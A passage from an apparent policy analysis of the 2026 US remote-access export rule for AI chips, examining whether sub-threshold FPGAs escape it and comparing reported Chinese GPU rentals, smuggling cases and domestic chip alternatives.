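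The limit is stricter than the AI Diffusion Rule's allowance for small orders, which let each customer buy chips totalling up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. But that allowance applied to purchases, while the new limit applies to the computing power that restricted firms can use at any one time.

### Chips below the 3A090 limits

A data centre that contains only FPGAs below the performance limits appears to be outside section 744.24, however many it rents to restricted firms. The section requires a licence to ship or transfer listed items, and these FPGAs are not among them. BIS did not lower the limits when it wrote the rule, as Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) confirms. The older section 744.23(a)(3) does not cover these FPGAs either, because it applies to the same class of products.

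A cloud company may need a licence under the older FPGA control, 3A001.a.7, to ship V80 cards to a data centre abroad, but apparently not to rent them out once they are there. Wiley's lawyers believe the rule narrows BIS's earlier position on cloud computing but does not completely overturn it, so the 2009 advice appears to still apply to such chips.

The outcome is less clear for a data centre with both covered GPUs and sub-threshold FPGAs, because lawyers describe the aggregate differently. In the National Law Review, Sheppard's lawyers define it as the sum across "all the chips in a group". WilmerHale limits it to advanced chips and the listed equipment that contains them.

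Suppose a data centre gives restricted firms access to 700 H100s and 1,000 VCK5000 cards. The GPUs add up to about 11.1 million TPP and the FPGAs to nearly 1.2 million. The data centre stays below the limit if only covered chips count. If every chip counts, the total of about 12.2 million exceeds the limit, and anyone who knowingly sends more covered chips there needs a licence. Sending FPGAs there would still not require one under this section.

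If every chip counted towards the limit, an operator could need a licence for chips that no restricted firm could use. For example, if restricted firms rented 11,000 VCK5000 cards from a data centre that rented H100s only to hospitals in Europe, the FPGAs alone would exceed the 12 million limit, and the operator would need a licence for new H100s. BIS says it aims to limit access to "significant volumes of advanced SI semiconductors", which fits WilmerHale's reading better. But elsewhere it refers to computing power in general, and a broad count would stop a data centre from adding FPGAs to a GPU service that was just below the limit. WilmerHale's reading is more likely to be right, but BIS could settle the matter by adding a sentence to the final rule.

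BIS can also notify individual companies that they need a licence for "specified" items because of the risk that these will end up in a restricted data centre. If "specified" means only the items that section 744.24 already covers, this power does not extend to sub-threshold FPGAs. If BIS may specify other items, it could use the power against a particular FPGA service without rewriting the rule.

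### American data centres and other restrictions

The National Law Review concludes that the wording of the remote access rule does not cover computing power rented from data centres inside the United States. A chip installed in Virginia has not been exported, and the regulations define an in-country transfer as one within a foreign country. Under section 744.24, a Chinese firm could rent 1,000 H100s in Oregon, but could rent them in Japan only if the operator there had a licence. WilmerHale notes that the rule has no exception for foreign data centres that American companies run.

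Amazon's F2 instances in Virginia and Oregon are thus outside the rule because of both their location and their chips, while those in London, Frankfurt and Tokyo are outside it only because of their chips. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote access to all of them, since the bill applies to any item under American export jurisdiction, whether or not the item is abroad.

This difference seems to follow from BIS's legal powers more than from any judgement that American data centres are safer. A Chinese company gets the same computing power from an H100 in either country. But American authorities can supervise a domestic cloud company more easily, and can order it to stop serving a customer.

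Other restrictions depend on the customer or the purpose, so they apply even to chips with low scores. The export regulations forbid Americans and American companies to provide certain services without a licence if they know the services will support weapons of mass destruction or a foreign military-intelligence agency. Treasury sanctions generally forbid them to provide services to people and companies whose assets the United States has blocked. An American cloud company that knowingly rented FPGAs to such a customer could break the law even if section 744.24 did not apply.

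The Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that need licences to receive American goods, is less useful for controlling remote rentals because it restricts shipments, and under the 2009 advice a rental is not a shipment. A listed company might therefore be unable to buy a V80 card but able to rent one remotely, unless sanctions or another restriction also applied to it.

### Whether BIS had the power, and whether older rentals were illegal

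Lawyers disagree about how far BIS could go without a new law. BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls", because restricted firms already needed licences to obtain the chips themselves. Section 744.24 requires a licence for the export or transfer of chips rather than for the rental contract, which supports this argument. Export rules have long taken into account what a buyer intends to do with a product.

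WilmerHale argues that the rule nevertheless seems to regulate a service that foreign companies provide, and that this may exceed the powers Congress has given BIS. One reason to doubt BIS's authority is that it had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently on the premise that it needed a new law. If existing law already let BIS control rentals, much of the bill would be unnecessary. But BIS's support for the bill does not prove that it lacks the power, because it may have wanted to remove any doubt.

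BIS's authority is probably strongest when an exporter ships new chips and knows how the buyer will use them. It is weaker when a data centre only changes its customers, since BIS then has to describe a change of use as a transfer. It may be weakest for the 90-day deadline for existing services, because the data centre may have received its chips years ago and changed nothing since. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition would require these data centres to get a licence.

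BIS also claims that the 2023 control already applied to some rentals. It says the control "is not, and has never been" limited to direct shipments to restricted firms. In its view, a chip was also "for" a restricted firm if the firm bought it, or if the firm was the exclusive or primary remote user of the data centre, with "primary" meaning more than half of the total computing power. BIS tells companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

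In the National Law Review, Sheppard's lawyers mock this as a discovery that rental to China had been illegal all along. BIS's claim is narrower, because a data centre could have complied with the old control if no restricted firm had more than half of its computing power. The table applies the older test and the new limit to four hypothetical data centres abroad, each with one restricted firm as a customer.

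| Chips in the data centre | Chips the firm uses | Firm's aggregate TPP | More than half? (2023 control) | Above 12 million? (2026 rule) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | 100 | 1.6 million | Yes | No |
| 1,000 H100s | 400 | 6.3 million | No | No |
| 10,000 H100s | 4,000 | 63 million | No | Yes |
| 20,000 VCK5000s | 20,000 | 23 million, if they count | Control does not apply | Rule does not apply |

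A rental below 12 million TPP may still need a licence. If BIS's interpretation holds, supplying the 100 GPUs for the small data centre in the first row needed one in 2023 and still does.

The case for BIS's interpretation depends on the word "for", which is broader than "to". In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS repeated that exporters needed licences for chips "for" restricted firms, and said this requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule. But Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* reports that BIS also said genuine data centre operators who otherwise followed the regulations did not have to stop using their chips. An operator with Chinese customers could easily have found that reassuring.

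The earlier cloud advice is the strongest evidence against BIS's interpretation. Wiley says that before the new rule, American export controls did not prevent data centres from offering this kind of remote access. Morrison Foerster call BIS's statements about past deployments "contestable". American courts generally expect an agency to give fair notice before it punishes someone, and a company could point to published advice that computing services were not exports. BIS's interpretation is a possible reading of the 2023 text, but it would be hard to use it to penalise a company that had relied on that advice. Neither control covers sub-threshold FPGAs, so none of this affects them.

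### Controls by chip, by quantity and by user

The remote access rule applies only if a rental meets three tests, which cover the chip, the quantity and the user. FPGAs below the 3A090 limits fail the chip test, so the rule does not cover renting them, regardless of the quantity or the user. BIS could rely more heavily on any of the three tests, and each choice would have different drawbacks.

A list of restricted chips is the simplest control for exporters, who can check a maker's published performance before a sale. It also does not affect most FPGA customers, including those who use F2 for genomics or video. BIS could cover more FPGAs by lowering the performance limit, but this would also cover many other products. A TPP limit of 1,000 would cover the VCK5000 (1,160), but also NVIDIA's T4 (1,040), a modest inference GPU, and it would still not cover the V80 or the FPGAs in F2. BIS could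 instead write a special limit for FPGAs, but it would have to explain why an FPGA needs a stricter limit than a GPU that does the same work faster.

**By quantity.** A quantity limit can reflect the fact that one V80 poses little threat while many thousands could do substantial work. If BIS counted sub-threshold chips and applied the rule even where no covered chip was present, a large FPGA cluster would no longer be exempt. The main difficulty is choosing what to count. Aggregate TPP measures how fast the chips could work, but not how long a customer uses them. A firm that rents 800 H100s for one day exceeds 12 million TPP and can do about 2.7 × 10²² FLOP, while a firm that rents 700 for a year stays below the limit and can do more than 300 times as much. Counting chip-hours would track training computation better, but operators would need to keep records of use, and BIS would have to trust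 or inspect them.

A limit designed for training also does little to restrict running models. The 47 V80s needed to hold the open model Kimi K3 have a combined TPP of about 33,000, and the 19 A100s that could also hold it have about 95,000. Both totals are less than 1% of the limit. BIS could lower the limit far enough to affect such systems, but that would also restrict many ordinary business customers. A restricted firm might also rent from several unrelated data centres, each with its own limit, and no single operator would see the total.

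Customer checks can work for any chip because they look at who is renting and for what purpose. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identities of foreign customers and report those that trained large AI models that could be used in cyberattacks. Such checks would apply inside the United States, where section 744.24 does not. They could also help the government notice when one firm makes several moderate rentals, if providers reported them to one place.

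Ownership is hard to trace, and a customer may hide behind a reseller or a newly created company. BIS has tried to address this by including indirect access and treating a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the result as layered checks, in which chip suppliers ask about their customers' customers. Each extra layer adds costs for law-abiding companies. A ban based only on the user would also stop a Chinese drug company from renting one FPGA to analyse genes, and might push such customers towards clouds outside American influence.

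One change could combine the user test with a quantity limit and drop the chip test for very large rentals. For instance, BIS could require a licence when a restricted firm gains access to more than 12 million TPP of any chips, but exempt smaller FPGA rentals. That limit equals about 10,000 VCK5000 cards or 25,000 F2 FPGAs. The rule would probably affect few existing customers, because hardly anyone needs that many FPGAs at once. It would also prevent little, since 25,000 F2 FPGAs could do only about a twentieth of a 10²⁵ FLOP run in 90 days. Restricted firms could still fine-tune models and run inference on a few cards. Stopping that would require a far lower limit or checks on what each customer does with the chips.

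## Reports of what restricted firms have rented

Until November 2026, many companies believed that Chinese firms could legally rent restricted GPUs in other countries. The hardware Chinese firms rented while they had this choice is evidence of what they find worth paying for. In the best-documented cases, they rented NVIDIA GPUs, often thousands at a time.

### Early rentals and Amazon's cloud

After the first controls of 2022, the voice-recognition company iFlytek rented NVIDIA A100s to develop AI products, although the United States had already blacklisted it. Techzine's *Chinese AI companies avoid US sanctions by using cloud services* takes this from the Financial Times, which relied on unnamed sources. According to the article, AI-Galaxy, a cloud company in Shanghai, charged $10 an hour for eight A100s, or $1.25 each. Amazon now charges $1.98 an hour for an F2 FPGA in Virginia. Per dollar,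 the A100 provided about seven times the FPGA's memory speed and 15 times its 8-bit arithmetic. The prices come from different years, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

Hale reports in *Chinese firms are gaining access to top US technology and AI* that in 2024 Reuters examined more than 50 tender documents in a Chinese public database. At least 11 state-linked bodies had sought restricted American technology or cloud services. Four of them named AWS as the provider and reached it through Chinese intermediaries. Shenzhen University paid 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) to use cloud servers with A100s and H100s. AWS said it complied with all applicable American laws.

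A tender shows what an organisation wanted, which may differ from what it received. The amounts can also be small. At $3 an hour, $28,000 pays for about 9,300 H100-hours, or roughly 1.3 × 10²² FLOP of training. That is plenty for fine-tuning but far too little to train a frontier model. Spent on F2 FPGAs, the same money would buy about a hundredth as much training. AWS had been renting out FPGAs since 2017, so customers with access to its cloud could have requested them instead.

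### Blackwell GPUs in Indonesia and Japan

The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs in an Indonesian data centre to train AI systems for finance and science. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, Tan (2026) considers that number enough to fine-tune a frontier model but orders of magnitude too small to train a new one.

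This probably understates what the chips can do. If they are B200s running at 40% of their 16-bit peak, 2,300 of them would complete 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU AI Act's threshold, in 56 days. But Tan's judgement holds for the largest recent models. A training run the size of Grok 4's, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would take the same chips nearly eight years.

Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to Tan. If Tencent had spent that money on F2 FPGAs at the Virginia price, it could have done about 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, which the B200s could do in five days.

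Tan also says that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trained their most advanced models mainly on NVIDIA chips in Southeast Asian data centres, but gives no chip numbers for either. There is weaker evidence that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group all developed their latest models on Blackwell GPUs. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* repeats this claim from Nikkei Asia, but it comes from a post on X by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher.

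In May 2026 Tan called such rentals perfectly legal. BIS has since claimed that its 2023 control already applied if a restricted firm used more than half of a data centre's computing power. On that reading, whether the control covered INF Tech's rental depends on how much of the Indonesian data centre's computing power the firm used.

Chinese firms could also have rented from data centres inside the United States. Tan thinks they mostly preferred other countries because American authorities can collect intelligence more easily at home. The same worry would apply to Amazon's F2 instances in Virginia and Oregon, and to some extent to any cloud run by an American company.

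### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents out NVIDIA GPUs from data centres in Southeast Asia, including some in Malaysia. Its customers include Chinese companies, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*. UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China* reports that the Financial Times named Alibaba as the largest of these customers.

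American officials are investigating whether Megaspeed, besides renting out chips, also sent some to China, which would have broken the export rules regardless of the law on cloud services. The Commerce Department opened the case in 2024, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. Singapore is looking into possible false declarations about servers shipped to Malaysia, and Malaysia is looking into whether chips then left the country. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites an October 2025 investigation that valued the chips diverted to China at around $2 billion. Megaspeed denies diverting any, and NVIDIA said in December 2025 that its own review had found no sign of diversion.

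Bloomberg has since raised doubts about NVIDIA's account, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). NVIDIA undercounted the chips Megaspeed had bought through hardware partners by 50,000. Two of the eight data centre operators that NVIDIA told Washington it had visited said they had no Megaspeed hardware. NVIDIA says it banned all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, yet Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, that November. NVIDIA's explanation is that the Commerce Department has since allowed it to send parts and replacements.

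The import records do not show where the chips went next. If they stayed in Malaysia, Megaspeed could have rented them to Alibaba or anyone else. If they went to China, they belong with the smuggling cases below. Either way, somebody was willing to pay about $45,000 per chip for NVIDIA's newest GPUs.

The table shows what it would take to replace the three largest reported groups of chips with F2 FPGAs. It assumes a 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion operations per second for each Blackwell GPU, 40% utilisation for the GPUs and 30% for the FPGAs. It also treats each GB300 in the trade records as one GPU.

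| Reported chips | Training in 90 days (FLOP) | F2 FPGAs with the same training speed | F2 FPGAs with the same memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, 2,300 Blackwell GPUs | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 770,000 | 40,000 |
| Tencent, 15,000 B200s | 1.05 × 10²⁶ | 5.0 million | 260,000 |
| Megaspeed's imports, 17,544 GB300s | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 5.8 million | 310,000 |

The last column is more favorable to Amazon's F2 instances, since it applies to generating text for one user at a time. Even by that measure, replacing INF Tech's rental would take 5,000 of the largest ones.

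The reported cases are only part of the overseas rental market. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October 2026 that chips in overseas data centres could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of that year, Singh reports. The institute also estimated that the share could reach about a third by the end of 2027, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. Both forecasts predate the remote access rule.

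### Before and after the remote access rule

A week before the rule took effect, Chinese firms were trying to reserve more NVIDIA capacity abroad. *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times, cites three unnamed people. They said that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed whether to reserve overseas capacity, that other companies had contacted data centre operators, and that smaller AI labs were considering the same. The firms feared that a scandal over links between NVIDIA's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive would push Congress to restrict remote access. The report does not mention any signed contracts.

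NVIDIA had already tightened its own terms early that month, telling data centre operators that at least 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*. The rule then required licences for large rentals. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) also reports that the Commerce Department threatened import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion.

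Firms' later actions are more useful evidence than the earlier rentals because they show where firms turn when NVIDIA GPUs become hard to rent. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, stepped up efforts to rent computing power in Europe and planned to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* attributes this to people familiar with the company. One of them said that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all overseas access, and that capacity inside China could not make up the shortfall. A weaker source, GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*, repeats a report that Moonshot gave up a $150 million deal for Blackwell GPUs in Indonesia.

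Z.AI, another developer, also expected the rule to delay its next flagship model. The model was already late, partly because American companies had become better at stopping rivals from training on their models' answers. The delay is therefore poor evidence of how much losing rented chips alone slows a developer.

The largest firms are shifting spending to Chinese chips, according to unnamed sources cited in The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) on NVIDIA chips and computing in 2027, and is considering moving up to half of its NVIDIA budget to domestic suppliers. Alibaba plans to spend more on chips from its own unit, T-Head. ByteDance plans to spend more on chips it designs itself while still buying from Huawei and Cambricon. The sources said the companies had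 not settled the amounts because they were waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule.

### The missing FPGAs, TPUs and Trainium chips

None of the cases above involves a restricted firm using FPGAs for large AI work. This is weak evidence about whether FPGAs could serve as a fallback, because until November 2026 a Chinese developer could rent H100s or B200s, which are far faster and come with mature software, and so had little reason to try anything weaker.

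Small FPGA rentals would also be hard to notice, because journalists and prosecutors look for restricted chips. Reuters was looking for restricted technology when it went through the tenders. A university that rented one F2 instance to fine-tune a model would have broken no chip rule and would not have made the news. But a training run that used hundreds of thousands of FPGAs would need more machines than any known FPGA cloud has publicly claimed, and the cloud company would certainly know about it.

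The weeks since the rule took effect are a better test, though a short one. People at or close to the affected firms have talked about Europe, Chinese chips and longer waits between models. If Moonshot had seen FPGAs as a practical way to train Kimi K4, it would have had good reason to try them before accepting a six-month delay. A firm looking for a few cards to run a small model would not appear in such reports.

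The lack of TPUs and Trainium chips in these cases is a little more surprising. Both compete with NVIDIA's best GPUs, and the old view that rental was not an export applied to them too. One likely reason is that a developer that has built its training programs on CUDA has to adapt them for another maker's chip. Another is that Google and Amazon rent these chips mainly through their own clouds, and Tan notes that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the American government collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad. A Chinese company worried about this would rather rent GPUs from a provider in Japan or Malaysia. The remote access rule now very probably limits the newest TPUs and Trainium chips in the same way as GPUs.

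### Licensed, Chinese and smuggled chips

A restricted firm that can no longer rent thousands of GPUs abroad can still get large amounts of computing power by buying American chips under licence, buying smuggled ones, or using Chinese chips. The table compares a typical chip from each route with the FPGA in Amazon's F2. The figures for Huawei's Ascend 910C, which reached the market in volume in 2025, are approximate. Huawei has since announced faster successors.

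| Chip | Route | 16-bit peak (trillion operations per second) | Memory speed (GB per second) | Peak compared with F2 | Memory speed compared with F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H200 | Licence | 989 | 4,800 | 110× | 10× |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | Chinese supplier | 780 | 3,200 | 87× | 7× |
| NVIDIA B200 | Smuggling | 2,250 | 8,000 | 250× | 17× |
| AMD VU47P | F2 rental | 9 | 460 | 1× | 1× |

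**Licensed chips.** The licensing policy of January 2026 looked like the largest of these sources. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that it would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200s. About 3,250 GPUs with the H200's arithmetic speed could do a 10²⁵ FLOP run in 90 days, so even 1% of that number would be a major resource. Tang and Tran put the H20, the weaker chip NVIDIA had earlier designed for China, at about a sixth of the H200's power. By that estimate, an H20 would have about 18 times the peak arithmetic speed of an F2 FPGA.

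Neither government has made these purchases easy. China has reportedly approved imports selectively, sometimes requiring buyers to also purchase a minimum number of Chinese chips. CNA reports that by November 2026 NVIDIA was "no longer shipping" the H200 to China, even though Washington had approved some sales. A legal route to buying the chips still exists, but firms cannot rely on it for now.

**Chinese chips.** Tang and Tran's estimate of a million H200s was more than twice the number of comparable accelerators they expected Chinese factories to make in 2026. They judge that the H200 is still better than Huawei's Ascend chips in software, in linking many chips together and in performance per watt, but that the gap narrows when engineers tune the whole system for Ascend.

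Huawei's software would have to be very poor for an F2 FPGA to match the 910C. If the software limited the 910C to 20% of its peak, the chip would still do 156 trillion operations per second, 58 times as many as an F2 FPGA running at 30% of its peak. At those rates, 10,000 910Cs, about 2% of half a million, would do the training work of nearly 600,000 F2 FPGAs.

Supply is the main difficulty. The Straits Times reports that Chinese factories cannot keep up with demand. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has struggled to expand, and Taiwan's TSMC has suspended some orders for advanced chips from Chinese designers since the November rule tightened the conditions for factories. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, expects T-Head's production to grow substantially only in 2027 or 2028. Wu also said that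 T-Head's current chips could already support the training of "ultra-large-scale" models. That claim needs outside confirmation, because Alibaba plans to list T-Head on the Hong Kong stock exchange and so has a reason to promote its chips.

Smuggled chips are the hardest to count. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two others with conspiring to divert servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. Khaleej Times reports that the Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that prosecutors say a substantial portion reached China. None of the three has been convicted. At the $45,000 per chip implied by the Malaysian import records, $2.5 billion would buy about 56,000 GPUs. This is a rough estimate, because servers contain other parts and older GPUs cost less. If a tenth of those GPUs reached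 China and performed like H100s, they could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP run in about 52 days.

Official records show smaller purchases. Khaleej Times reports that a Chinese university with close ties to the military bought H200s in October 2026 despite being on an American blacklist. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reports that more than one blacklisted university had obtained NVIDIA chips. dpa-AFX's *US Govt. Confirms Investigating Megaspeed Over Chip Exports* quotes the American government as saying it had charged 17 defendants in six smuggling investigations.

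In February 2026 Tang and Tran warned that tighter control of cloud access could push firms to buy hardware, including smuggled hardware. Khaleej Times reported similar behaviour in the days before the rule, when traders in China began stockpiling restricted NVIDIA chips. Smuggled GPUs are legally risky and expensive, and they come without reliable support from the maker. A company that wants to keep doing business with American suppliers may not accept these drawbacks. Rented FPGAs avoid them but are too slow for large training jobs.

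### Work for which a firm might choose FPGAs

Chinese firms seem to be short of computing power mainly for training, the task FPGAs are worst at. Ganglani reports that Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, told analysts that the company's cloud business mostly runs finished models and could do so on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. Its president, Martin Lau, said that training the next version of its Hunyuan model would take longer. Executives on an earnings call have an interest in calming investors, but Lau's admission makes their other claims more believable. If Tencent is right, Chinese chips can already handle the work for which FPGAs would be most useful.

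Smaller organisations may be worse off. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance can place large orders or design their own chips, while a university or start-up may have to wait. A smaller organisation could run a small model on a few rented FPGAs. Shenzhen University's $28,000 would rent one F2 FPGA for about 19 months, which would generate about 1.9 billion tokens with Llama 3.1 8B at the speed of the Cruella experiment. The same amount would rent an H100 at $3 an hour for long enough to generate about 34 billion tokens, if it served many requests at a modest total of 1,000 tokens per second.

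The university may still be able to rent that H100, because the remote access rule does not cover data centres inside the United States or foreign ones that stay below its limit. Even if it could not rent any covered chip, older GPUs that also fall below the 3A090 limits would be an alternative to FPGAs. NVIDIA's T4 has twice the peak 8-bit throughput assumed for F2's FPGA, and it runs ordinary CUDA software. Its memory is slower, at about 320 gigabytes per second against 460, so a well-designed FPGA circuit could generate text for a single user somewhat faster, but whoever rented the FPGA would first have to find or build that circuit.

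FPGAs would become more attractive if cloud companies refused to rent Chinese customers any GPUs, including old ones. A chipmaker can restrict customers more tightly than the law does, as NVIDIA did with its 51% condition, but NVIDIA's conditions on its own chips do not bind a cloud that rents out AMD's FPGAs. A small organisation with hardware engineers might well then choose FPGAs to run a compact model for a few users or to fine-tune one occasionally. It might also choose them today for genomics, video or signal processing, where an FPGA is often the right chip.
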